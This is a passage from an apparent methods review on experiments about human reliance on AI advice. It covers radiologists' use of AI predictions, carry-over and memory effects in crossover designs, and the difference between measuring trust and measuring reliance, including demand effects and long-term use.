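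The same check provides little evidence about accuracy. The two estimates of the AI's effect on error would have had to differ by roughly 0.035 to be significantly different. That is nearly four times the effect of the clinical history, so the check could easily have missed an important bias, as weak tests for carry-over often do. The radiologists had also studied the 50 examples before their first block, so even this comparison does not show how people read X-rays with no experience of the AI.

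The researchers also checked whether AI predictions shown in the first session still influenced radiologists' judgments in the second. For each radiologist, they compared second-session reports on patients first seen with the AI's prediction and patients first seen without it. If radiologists remembered the predictions, their reports on the first group should have been closer to the AI's predictions. The researchers found no such effect, although predictions clearly changed reports made in the same session.

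This is a stronger test than most checks for carry-over because it compares patients read by the same radiologist. It would also detect carry-over in radiologists who had forgotten the AI's prediction but remembered their own earlier answer, since the AI had already influenced that answer. It could still miss a small effect.

It also would not detect a general change in how radiologists read X-rays. All 33 radiologists in the four-session design used the AI in the first session. In the second session, their reports without AI were about 0.017 closer to the AI's predictions than their reports without AI in the first, a shift more than 40% as large as the immediate effect of seeing a prediction. They may have started assigning probabilities as the AI does for every patient, including those they had first seen without it. They may also have improved through practice, which would bring them closer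 to any fairly accurate AI. A group that worked without AI in all four sessions would help separate these explanations.

Radiologists became faster with practice, spending about 80 seconds less on each case in the fourth session than in the first. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the software, but recognising a patient may also make radiologists faster.

The radiologists' average error without AI also fell by about 0.023 between the first and fourth sessions, more than twice the effect of the clinical history. The published standard errors are for comparisons between each session and the new-patient design, so they do not measure the uncertainty in this improvement. If the improvement is real, order affected accuracy, but this would not necessarily bias the estimated effect of the AI, because every session included all four conditions.

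The researchers also tested whether the AI's effect on error differed between sessions and designs, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.92). But the standard errors of these differences were mostly around 0.009, so the test could have missed a difference as large as the effect of the history.

### How radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own

To explain why an accurate AI did not help, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist's judgment changed on seeing its prediction. The model uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30/70, or 0.43. In simplified form, the equation is

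log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from AI + *d* × log odds without AI

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the ratio of how likely its prediction would be if the finding were present to how likely it would be if the finding were absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, which the researchers call automation neglect.

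Radiologists can also mistakenly treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist and the AI each estimate a 30% probability for one patient. A probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.18, and 30% to odds of 0.43, so the AI's prediction alone multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If its evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the combined odds would be 0.43 × 2.4, or about 1.04, which is a probability of 51%. But if both based their estimates on exactly the same shadow in the X-ray, the probability is still 30%.

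In the study's best-fitting model, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. This model fitted significantly better than two models in which they allow for the overlap. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would report about 37%. Here the two mistakes partly offset each other, because giving the AI little weight limits the harm from counting the same evidence twice. Training radiologists to rely more on the AI could therefore make their judgments worse unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

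Giving the AI's predictions too little weight cannot by itself explain why they sometimes did harm. A radiologist with *d* = 1 and a smaller *b* adjusts in the right direction but not far enough. If the adjustment changes the decision, the new decision is the one that the full evidence supports.

Neglecting the overlap can lead a radiologist to adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, and that the AI usually predicts 40% for X-rays that look as suspicious to the radiologist as this one. If the AI predicts 25% for this X-ray, the radiologist should lower the estimate, but one who neglects the overlap may raise it because 25% is above 15%. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, whereas under the models that allowed for the overlap, they should have lowered them.

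Agarwal and colleagues also compared two changes in the radiologist's assessment for each judgment: the change the AI's prediction would justify if it were independent of the radiologist's own reading, and the change it justified given that reading. They grouped the judgments by how the two changes compared.

| Change if the evidence were independent | Share of judgments | Effect of AI on error |
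|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than justified | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, larger than justified | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI did the most harm where the model predicted that it would mislead people. The three effects average almost zero. The grouping uses the radiologists' reports without AI, so chance variation in those reports may have contributed to the pattern.

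The evidence that radiologists neglected the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. The researchers repeated the analysis after correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities for systematic errors, such as reporting 40% for findings that were present 20% of the time. The model in which radiologists neglect the overlap still fitted best, but *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. The apparent under-weighting may therefore come largely from how radiologists use the probability scale.

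The researchers also calculated who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, given how radiologists used the AI. If missing a finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees it. The recommendation to keep radiologists and AI separate therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists currently make in combining the two, which training might correct.

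### Why the model needs the same radiologist and patient twice

Measuring the AI's influence on a report requires knowing what the same radiologist would have reported for that patient without the AI. Another radiologist's report is a poor substitute because radiologists differ so much. The new-patient design can therefore show the AI's average effect but not how much weight a radiologist gave it in a particular case. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the model from the other two designs, which provided 11,420 pairs of judgments by 68 radiologists.

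They also needed the radiologists' unaided reports to estimate how much the AI's predictions added. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from those reports and the AI's predictions. If adding the AI's predictions to the reports improves the model's estimates only slightly, most of the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologists'.

A radiologist may give different answers to the same X-ray on different days, so not all of the difference between their aided and unaided reports is due to the AI. To reduce this problem, the researchers used other radiologists' reports on the same patient to isolate the part of each unaided report that reflected the case rather than a momentary slip.

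Memory could still make the weight on the AI look lower than it is. In the four-session design, a radiologist who remembers the AI's prediction from an earlier session may use it when reading the X-ray without AI. The reports with and without AI will then be similar, as if the AI had little influence. In the AI-last design, radiologists may stick to their own earlier answer, as the veterinary radiologists who judged before seeing the AI seemed to do. Because both kinds of memory reduce *b*, agreement between the designs would not rule them out.

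The researchers could partly check this by splitting the four-session data by which reading came first. When the reading without AI came first, memory of the AI's prediction could not have influenced it. If *b* is clearly higher for those pairs than for pairs in which the reading with AI came first, radiologists probably remembered the AI's predictions.

### Order in ordinary multi-reader studies

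Most crossover studies in radiology address the simpler question of whether readers (the people who interpret the images) are more accurate with a particular AI than without it. Companies may need this evidence for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives manufacturers recommendations for testing computer-assisted detection devices in radiology before they go on sale. The recommendations are not binding, and study designs vary considerably.

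In some studies, all participants read without AI first. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five doctors read 82 X-rays alone and then read them again with AI four weeks later. The researchers fixed this order so that exposure to the AI could not affect the unaided readings. But with this order, any improvement from practice or from remembering a case is counted as a benefit of the AI.

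Other studies show the AI's output immediately after the unaided reading. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) warns that this sequence may bias results through reading order or recall, and uses a randomised crossover instead.

*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compared two AI settings, one designed to miss fewer abnormalities and the other to raise fewer false alarms. Six radiologists read every case alone and then with one setting. A month later, they read every case alone again and then with the other setting.

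The order of the two settings was random, but the AI always came second in the comparison between AI and no AI. Order effects are therefore less likely to distort the comparison between settings. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control statistically for repeated exposure or reading order. Everyone read the same cases without AI twice, so any gain in accuracy from the first unaided reading to the second would show the combined effect of practice, memory and earlier use of the AI.

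A more balanced design reverses the order for half the cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, each of 16 readers read 15 prostate scans with AI and 15 without it, then read the same scans four weeks later with the conditions swapped. But if readers remember what the AI found when they later see the same scan without AI, the measured benefit will still be too small.

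EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 crossover study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, published in *Academic Radiology*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial AI products, with 14 days between sessions. None of the products consistently improved accuracy, and some led to more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case.

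According to EMJ, the order of the cases was random, but its account does not give the order of the conditions. If the Munich radiologists began without AI, practice alone could account for time savings of 6 to 17 seconds. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists became about 80 seconds faster over four sessions for reasons other than the AI. However, those radiologists were learning new software, so the Munich radiologists may have improved less with practice.

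Five readers are also too few to represent radiologists in general. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of their radiologists became more accurate with AI. If each of five readers had a 48% chance of improving, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that at least four changed in the same direction. Having the five read more X-rays would make their own results more precise but would not show how other radiologists would respond.

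### Whether readers remember the cases

These studies used pauses of two weeks to a month. The four-session experiment provides the best evidence among them that two weeks is enough, because AI predictions from the first session had no detectable influence on the second. Each session contained 60 patients, and a reader may be more likely to remember a smaller set or a striking case, so the same pause might not be enough in every study.

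Researchers could test memory more directly by varying the time between readings of the same case. If readers remember cases, their two reports on a patient should be more alike after two weeks than after six. The four-session design contains both intervals, so Agarwal and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing data. They would have to account for general improvement between sessions and for the two readings taking place under different conditions.

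## What these designs can and cannot show about trust

Accepting an AI's recommendation is reliance, and people may rely on an AI more without thinking any better of it. Yet researchers often treat a rise in agreement with an AI as a rise in trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations, and concluded that trust grew as participants received more information from the AI.

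### Other reasons why agreement rises

| What else changed | Why people may follow the AI more | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The cases became harder | They are less sure of their own answers | Rotate the same cases through every condition and measure accuracy without AI |
| People had less information | Their own judgment deserves less weight | Give them the same facts in every condition |
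| People made less effort | Accepting advice is quicker than checking it | Counterbalance the order and keep the payment and the time needed for checking the same |
| The advice matched what they already thought | They would have given that answer anyway | Record a first judgment and analyse the disagreements |

If a person and an AI make equally accurate estimates and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. If the cases become harder for the person but not for the AI, so that the person's typical error doubles, the best weight rises to 0.8. A sensible person would then follow the AI much more closely without changing their opinion of it. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, participants agreed with the AI less once they had a fact it lacked, as they should have whatever they thought of it.

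Final agreement with the AI can fall even when people switch to its answer in a larger share of disagreements. On easy cases, a person's first answer might match the AI's 80% of the time, and the person might switch in 20% of the disagreements, so final agreement is 84%. On hard cases, the first answer might match only 60% of the time, and the person might switch in 50% of the disagreements, so final agreement is 80%.

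Effort is difficult to separate from trust because trust may be the reason people stop checking. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them. Someone will check an AI's advice more carefully to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss than to classify the mood of a tweet, but may trust the AI equally in both cases. To study trust, a researcher can keep the effort of checking and the value of a right answer constant, and vary what people learn about the AI's record. Time spent on each case helps measure effort, but adjusting for it statistically may remove part of the effect of trust.

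### Asking people about trust

Some researchers call a questionnaire score "perceived trust" and behaviour "demonstrated trust". By this definition, more reliance is more demonstrated trust, but reliance does not measure participants' attitudes.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings, but only a minority used the common measures of trust. Eight asked people how confident they were in their decisions, five used a scale of trust in automation and four asked about perceived trust. The review left out experiments that measured only agreement or switching, so it can't show how common it is to infer trust from behaviour alone.

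Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, measured both trust and reliance in two experiments with 545 people in total. Participants classified 20 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sorted 20 noisy photographs into 16 categories. Half could ask for the AI's advice. For the others, software decided when to show it, based on a model of when advice would improve people's answers. After the last case, participants rated eight statements about the system from 1 to 5.

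| Task | Who decided when to show advice | Decisions that matched the advice | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Participant | 96% | 3.32 |
| Emails | Software | 85% | 3.04 |
| Photographs | Participant | 93% | 2.90 |
| Photographs | Software | 91% | 3.06 |

In the email task, both trust and reliance were significantly lower when the software decided (*p* = 0.003 and *p* < 0.001). Neither difference was significant in the photograph task. The experiments also capped advice at either 6 or 14 of the 20 cases. In the photograph task, the higher cap raised trust from 2.83 to 3.13 but did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. They already followed it more than 90% of the time, so there was little room for an increase.

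These results fit the idea that trust and reliance tend to move together, but the email result has another explanation. People who ask for advice are probably unsure of the answer and ready to accept help, while those who receive it unasked may already have made up their minds. Giacchetta and colleagues made the cases similar by comparing the two groups only on emails for which the software would have offered advice, but participants who could choose still asked about only some of them. The experiment also did not record participants' judgments before they saw advice, so the 96% and 85% include people who would have given the same answer without it.

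The ratings may also concern more than the advice. When the software withheld advice, it displayed a message that the AI system had determined that no assistance was needed. A participant who disagreed might have given "the system" a low rating while still thinking highly of its advice. The scale covers several things, including the system's reliability, its speed and whether people like using it, so its average can change without any change in people's willingness to depend on the AI.

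Giacchetta and colleagues compared group averages, which cannot show whether the people who trusted the AI more were the ones who followed it more. A within-subject experiment can come closer to showing this if each person rates their trust in two AIs and makes decisions with both. The researcher can then check whether the people whose trust rose most from one AI to the other also increased their reliance most.

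A weak relationship in such data may only reflect poor measurement. If a block contains six disagreements, a single decision changes the switch fraction by 17 percentage points. In standard measurement theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust × reliability of reliance)

where the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not chance. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be only 0.34. More disagreements per person would help, and so would reporting the reliability of both measures.

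Asking participants between blocks how much they trust the AI can also change their reliance in the next block, because someone who has just rated an AI highly may feel they should follow it. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning some participants to answer the trust questions only at the end.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

A researcher could measure trust perfectly and still not know whether people use advice well. Guo and colleagues' framework separates two reasons why people do worse than they could: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, which causes reliance loss, and following it in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss.

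The framework considers only cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers knowing how likely each is to be right, given everything visible about the case. The possible gain is the ideal decision-maker's score minus the score from always choosing the person's own answer or always choosing the AI's, whichever is better on average.

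reliance loss = (ideal score − best score at the person's rate of following) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate of following − actual score) / possible gain

Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI about 100 photographs, and there are two possible answers for each photograph, so either the person or the AI is right every time.

| Photographs | AI right | Person right |
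|---|---|---|
| 50 clear | 40 | 10 |
| 50 blurred | 15 | 35 |

Always following the AI gives 55 right answers, and never following it gives 45. An ideal decision-maker who can see only whether a photograph is blurred follows the AI only on the clear ones, which gives 40 + 35 = 75. The possible gain over always following the AI is therefore 20.

Ana and Ben both follow the AI 70 times. Ana follows it on all 50 clear photographs and 20 of the blurred ones. On average she gets 67 right: 40 of the clear ones, 6 of the blurred ones on which she follows the AI, and 21 of the blurred ones on which she doesn't. This is the highest expected score for anyone who follows the AI 70 times with the same information. Ben can't tell when the AI is likely to be right, so he follows it on 35 of each kind and averages 52.

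| | Times followed | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 70 | 67 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ben | 70 | 52 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Ana and Ben have the same switch fraction and might give the same answers to a trust questionnaire, yet Ana gets 15 more cases right. Ana would reach the ideal score if she ignored the AI on blurred photographs and so followed it only 50 times. But if Ben followed it 50 times without learning to tell the cases apart, he would average 50 right answers, two fewer than before. His reliance loss would fall to zero, but his discrimination loss would rise to 1.25. Lowering people's trust in an AI they follow too often can therefore make their decisions worse.

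Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Most of the score people lost came from accepting the wrong recommendations. They also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much.

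In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, always following the AI would have been more accurate than what participants actually did in every condition. The ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than always following the AI. Accepting the AI's advice more often was therefore mostly good for accuracy, whatever it showed about trust. The experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people could add anything to the AI's judgment.

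The size of the discrimination loss depends heavily on the benchmark. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases it was then scored on. With reviews or exam questions, this is close to giving it the answers in advance, so the measured loss can include distinctions that nobody could have made. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that grouped similar cases. Dividing by the possible gain can also make small losses look large when there is little to gain, as with the hotel reviews. The framework does not cover numerical estimates, where people can settle on a value between their own and the AI's.

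### Guessing the hypothesis

Participants who see several conditions may guess the hypothesis, as Greenwald warned. If they then behave as they think the researcher wants, this is a demand effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) quotes a warning by three other economists that such effects "are likely to be stronger in a within design".

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested how much demand could matter by deliberately creating it in seven online experiments. About 19,000 people took part, completing 11 standard tasks such as dividing money with a stranger or working for pay. The researchers told some participants that they expected people given these instructions to do more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. These messages changed behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the change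 was not significant. A stronger message, that participants would be doing the researchers a favour by complying, changed behaviour by about 0.6 standard deviations.

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, the weight of advice had a standard deviation of about 0.37 among people who received an algorithm's advice. A change of 0.13 standard deviations would therefore be about 0.05, much less than the 0.15 difference they found between the algorithm and human labels. A change of 0.6 standard deviations would be about 0.22, more than enough to explain that difference. The smaller figure is the better guide because most experiments don't ask participants for a favour or do anything as explicit, although none of the 11 tasks involved advice from an AI.

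Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the purpose or the hypothesis. Telling them did not change the results, and even offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis produced no detectable change on average.

This null result is reassuring about survey experiments in which each person sees one condition, but less so about within-subject designs. Mummolo and Peterson point out that a participant in a between-subject experiment has to work out what other people are seeing to help the researcher. In a within-subject experiment, a helpful participant only has to give a higher rating the second time. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests that the null result could also arise because many online participants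 hardly read what is in front of them. If so, radiologists who study every screen carefully might respond more to what they think the researcher wants.

Jordan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about within-subject designs. When they asked the same people more than once, the estimated effects mostly shrank. The effects should have grown if people had been using the contrast between conditions to confirm the hypothesis. But people's wish to give consistent answers could have hidden a weaker wish to please the researchers. The study also asked about political opinions, which may differ from ratings of an AI in this respect.

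Experimenter demand is most worrying when the true effect is close to zero. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four well-known results by pushing participants in opposite directions in the two conditions being compared. They could not eliminate or reverse any of the effects in three groups of participants, but they did find false positives in the larger online samples when there was no real effect. A small but significant rise in trust after people see explanations is therefore more doubtful than a large one. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

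A study of AI advice could use the same method by telling one extra group that people are expected to follow the AI more when it gives explanations, and another that they are expected to follow it less. Suppose explanations raised the switch fraction by 12 points in the first group and 7 in the second. If participants in the ordinary experiment felt less pressure than either group, the effect without any demand would lie between 7 and 12 points. Trust ratings need this check at least as much as decisions do, since a participant can raise a rating without losing money but may lose a bonus by following bad advice.

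### Judging systems side by side or alone

Comparing two AIs can change how people judge them, even if they have no wish to please anyone. Someone who uses a single AI that is right 80% of the time may have no idea whether that is good. After using another that is right 90% of the time, they may find the first disappointing. Psychologists call judging an option on its own separate evaluation, and judging it alongside another joint evaluation. Which of the two people use affects decisions such as how much they will pay for consumer goods.

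Logg and colleagues had found that people prefer algorithmic advice, but some earlier experiments that found an aversion to algorithms had asked people to choose. The team therefore tested whether the preference would reverse when people considered both advisers together. In the experiment, 154 people recruited through a US university estimated a man's weight from a photograph. One group received advice from an algorithm and a second received advice from another participant, and neither group heard about the alternative. The average weight of advice was 0.50 for the algorithm and 0.35 for the other participant. A third group read about both advisers and chose one, and 39 of its 52 members (75%) chose the algorithm.

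People therefore still preferred the algorithm when they compared the two advisers directly, but the experiment does not show whether the comparison made that preference stronger or weaker, because choice and weight of advice are different measures. If 75% of people thought the algorithm very slightly better, 75% would choose it, even though they might have given both advisers almost the same weight. People in the third group also chose before seeing advice from either adviser, and then saw advice from only one. In a crossover, people use both systems and can compare their results, so they may react quite differently.

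One argument for within-subject designs is that real users do compare systems. A hospital may try several products before buying one, and someone who subscribes to two chatbots may put the same question to both. An experiment that shows each participant only one AI would leave out the comparison that shapes these users' opinions. Greenwald's test is that a design should resemble the setting of interest, so an experiment about these users should include that comparison.

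That reply does not apply to a nurse who must use whatever system the hospital bought. It also applies less well to comparisons that users rarely make. People may compare two chatbots, but few will ever use one AI with explanations for 20 cases and without them for the next 20.

A crossover can give separate answers for a nurse who uses only one system and for hospital buyers who compare two. In the first block, participants have seen only one system, so the difference between the groups reflects how people judge each system on its own, as long as the instructions have not described what comes next. In the second block, participants can compare the new system with the old one. Suppose the better AI scores 0.2 points higher on trust in the first block and 0.6 points higher in the second. The pooled difference of 0.4 describes neither the nurse nor the buyers, so the researcher should report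 both figures. The increase might also come from other kinds of carry-over, but someone who switches between the systems in practice would experience those too.

### From one session to months of use

An hour-long experiment can measure how people treat an unfamiliar AI and how they react to its first mistakes, but it is a poor test of how they treat an AI they have used every day for a year. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. Even the three sessions in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study covered less than a week.

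One obstacle is that good systems make few errors. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, 45% of participants will see no errors in a session of 40 cases, while a professional who handles 50 cases a day will see about 100 errors in 100 working days. Researchers can make the AI err more often, as Chen, Liao and colleagues did, but they then measure trust in a less reliable AI.

Each new error should also matter less to someone with more experience of an AI. Suppose two people believe that an AI is right 80% of the time. One has a vague impression, worth about as much as 10 cases, and the other has seen 1,000. Both then see 20 cases in which the AI is right 12 times. If they simply combine the old evidence with the new, the newcomer's estimate falls to 67% and the experienced user's to 79.6%. A laboratory experiment with newcomers would therefore exaggerate how much a run of errors damages an established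 user's trust. An experienced user might still react strongly to such a run, however, by concluding that the system had changed.

Months of use can also change things that a single session holds constant. People may develop habits, lose the skill needed to check the advice, or learn from colleagues which cases the AI handles badly. Some may also stop using the AI. A long study that measures trust only among the remaining users will then find high trust partly because people who distrusted it have left.

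Researchers can study some effects of long-term use in a short experiment by comparing people who already use a system with newcomers. But the two groups will differ in other ways, since people who like an AI are more likely to have kept using it. It would be stronger to randomly assign who gets access first and repeat the same short test every month. The test should include some cases without AI, to separate growing trust from declining skill.

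### Trust in one AI or in AI generally

When the conditions use different AI systems, people's trust may change in one system, in the interface or in AI in general. Comparing two systems cannot detect a general change. If errors by one AI make people doubt every AI, trust in both systems falls and the difference may stay the same.

A researcher could test this by giving some participants a first block with an AI that makes many conspicuous errors and others a first block with few errors. Within each group, the researcher would then randomly change the AI, the interface, both or neither. The figures in this invented example are the differences in second-block trust between people who saw many errors and people who saw few.

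| | Same interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Same AI | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| New AI | −0.3 | −0.2 |

In this example, trust is 0.2 points lower even when both the AI and the interface are new, so this part of the loss has spread to AI in general, or at least to any AI in the same experiment. Trust drops by another 0.1 points if the interface stays the same, and by another 0.5 if the AI does. Most of the lost trust therefore concerns the particular AI that made the errors.

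The design works only if participants notice and believe that the AI has changed. Some may assume that the two AIs are the same program under different names, particularly if the screens look alike. Researchers should ask participants afterwards whether they believed the AIs were different. They should also make clear whether each trust question refers to the AI just used, AI advice on this kind of task, or AI in general.
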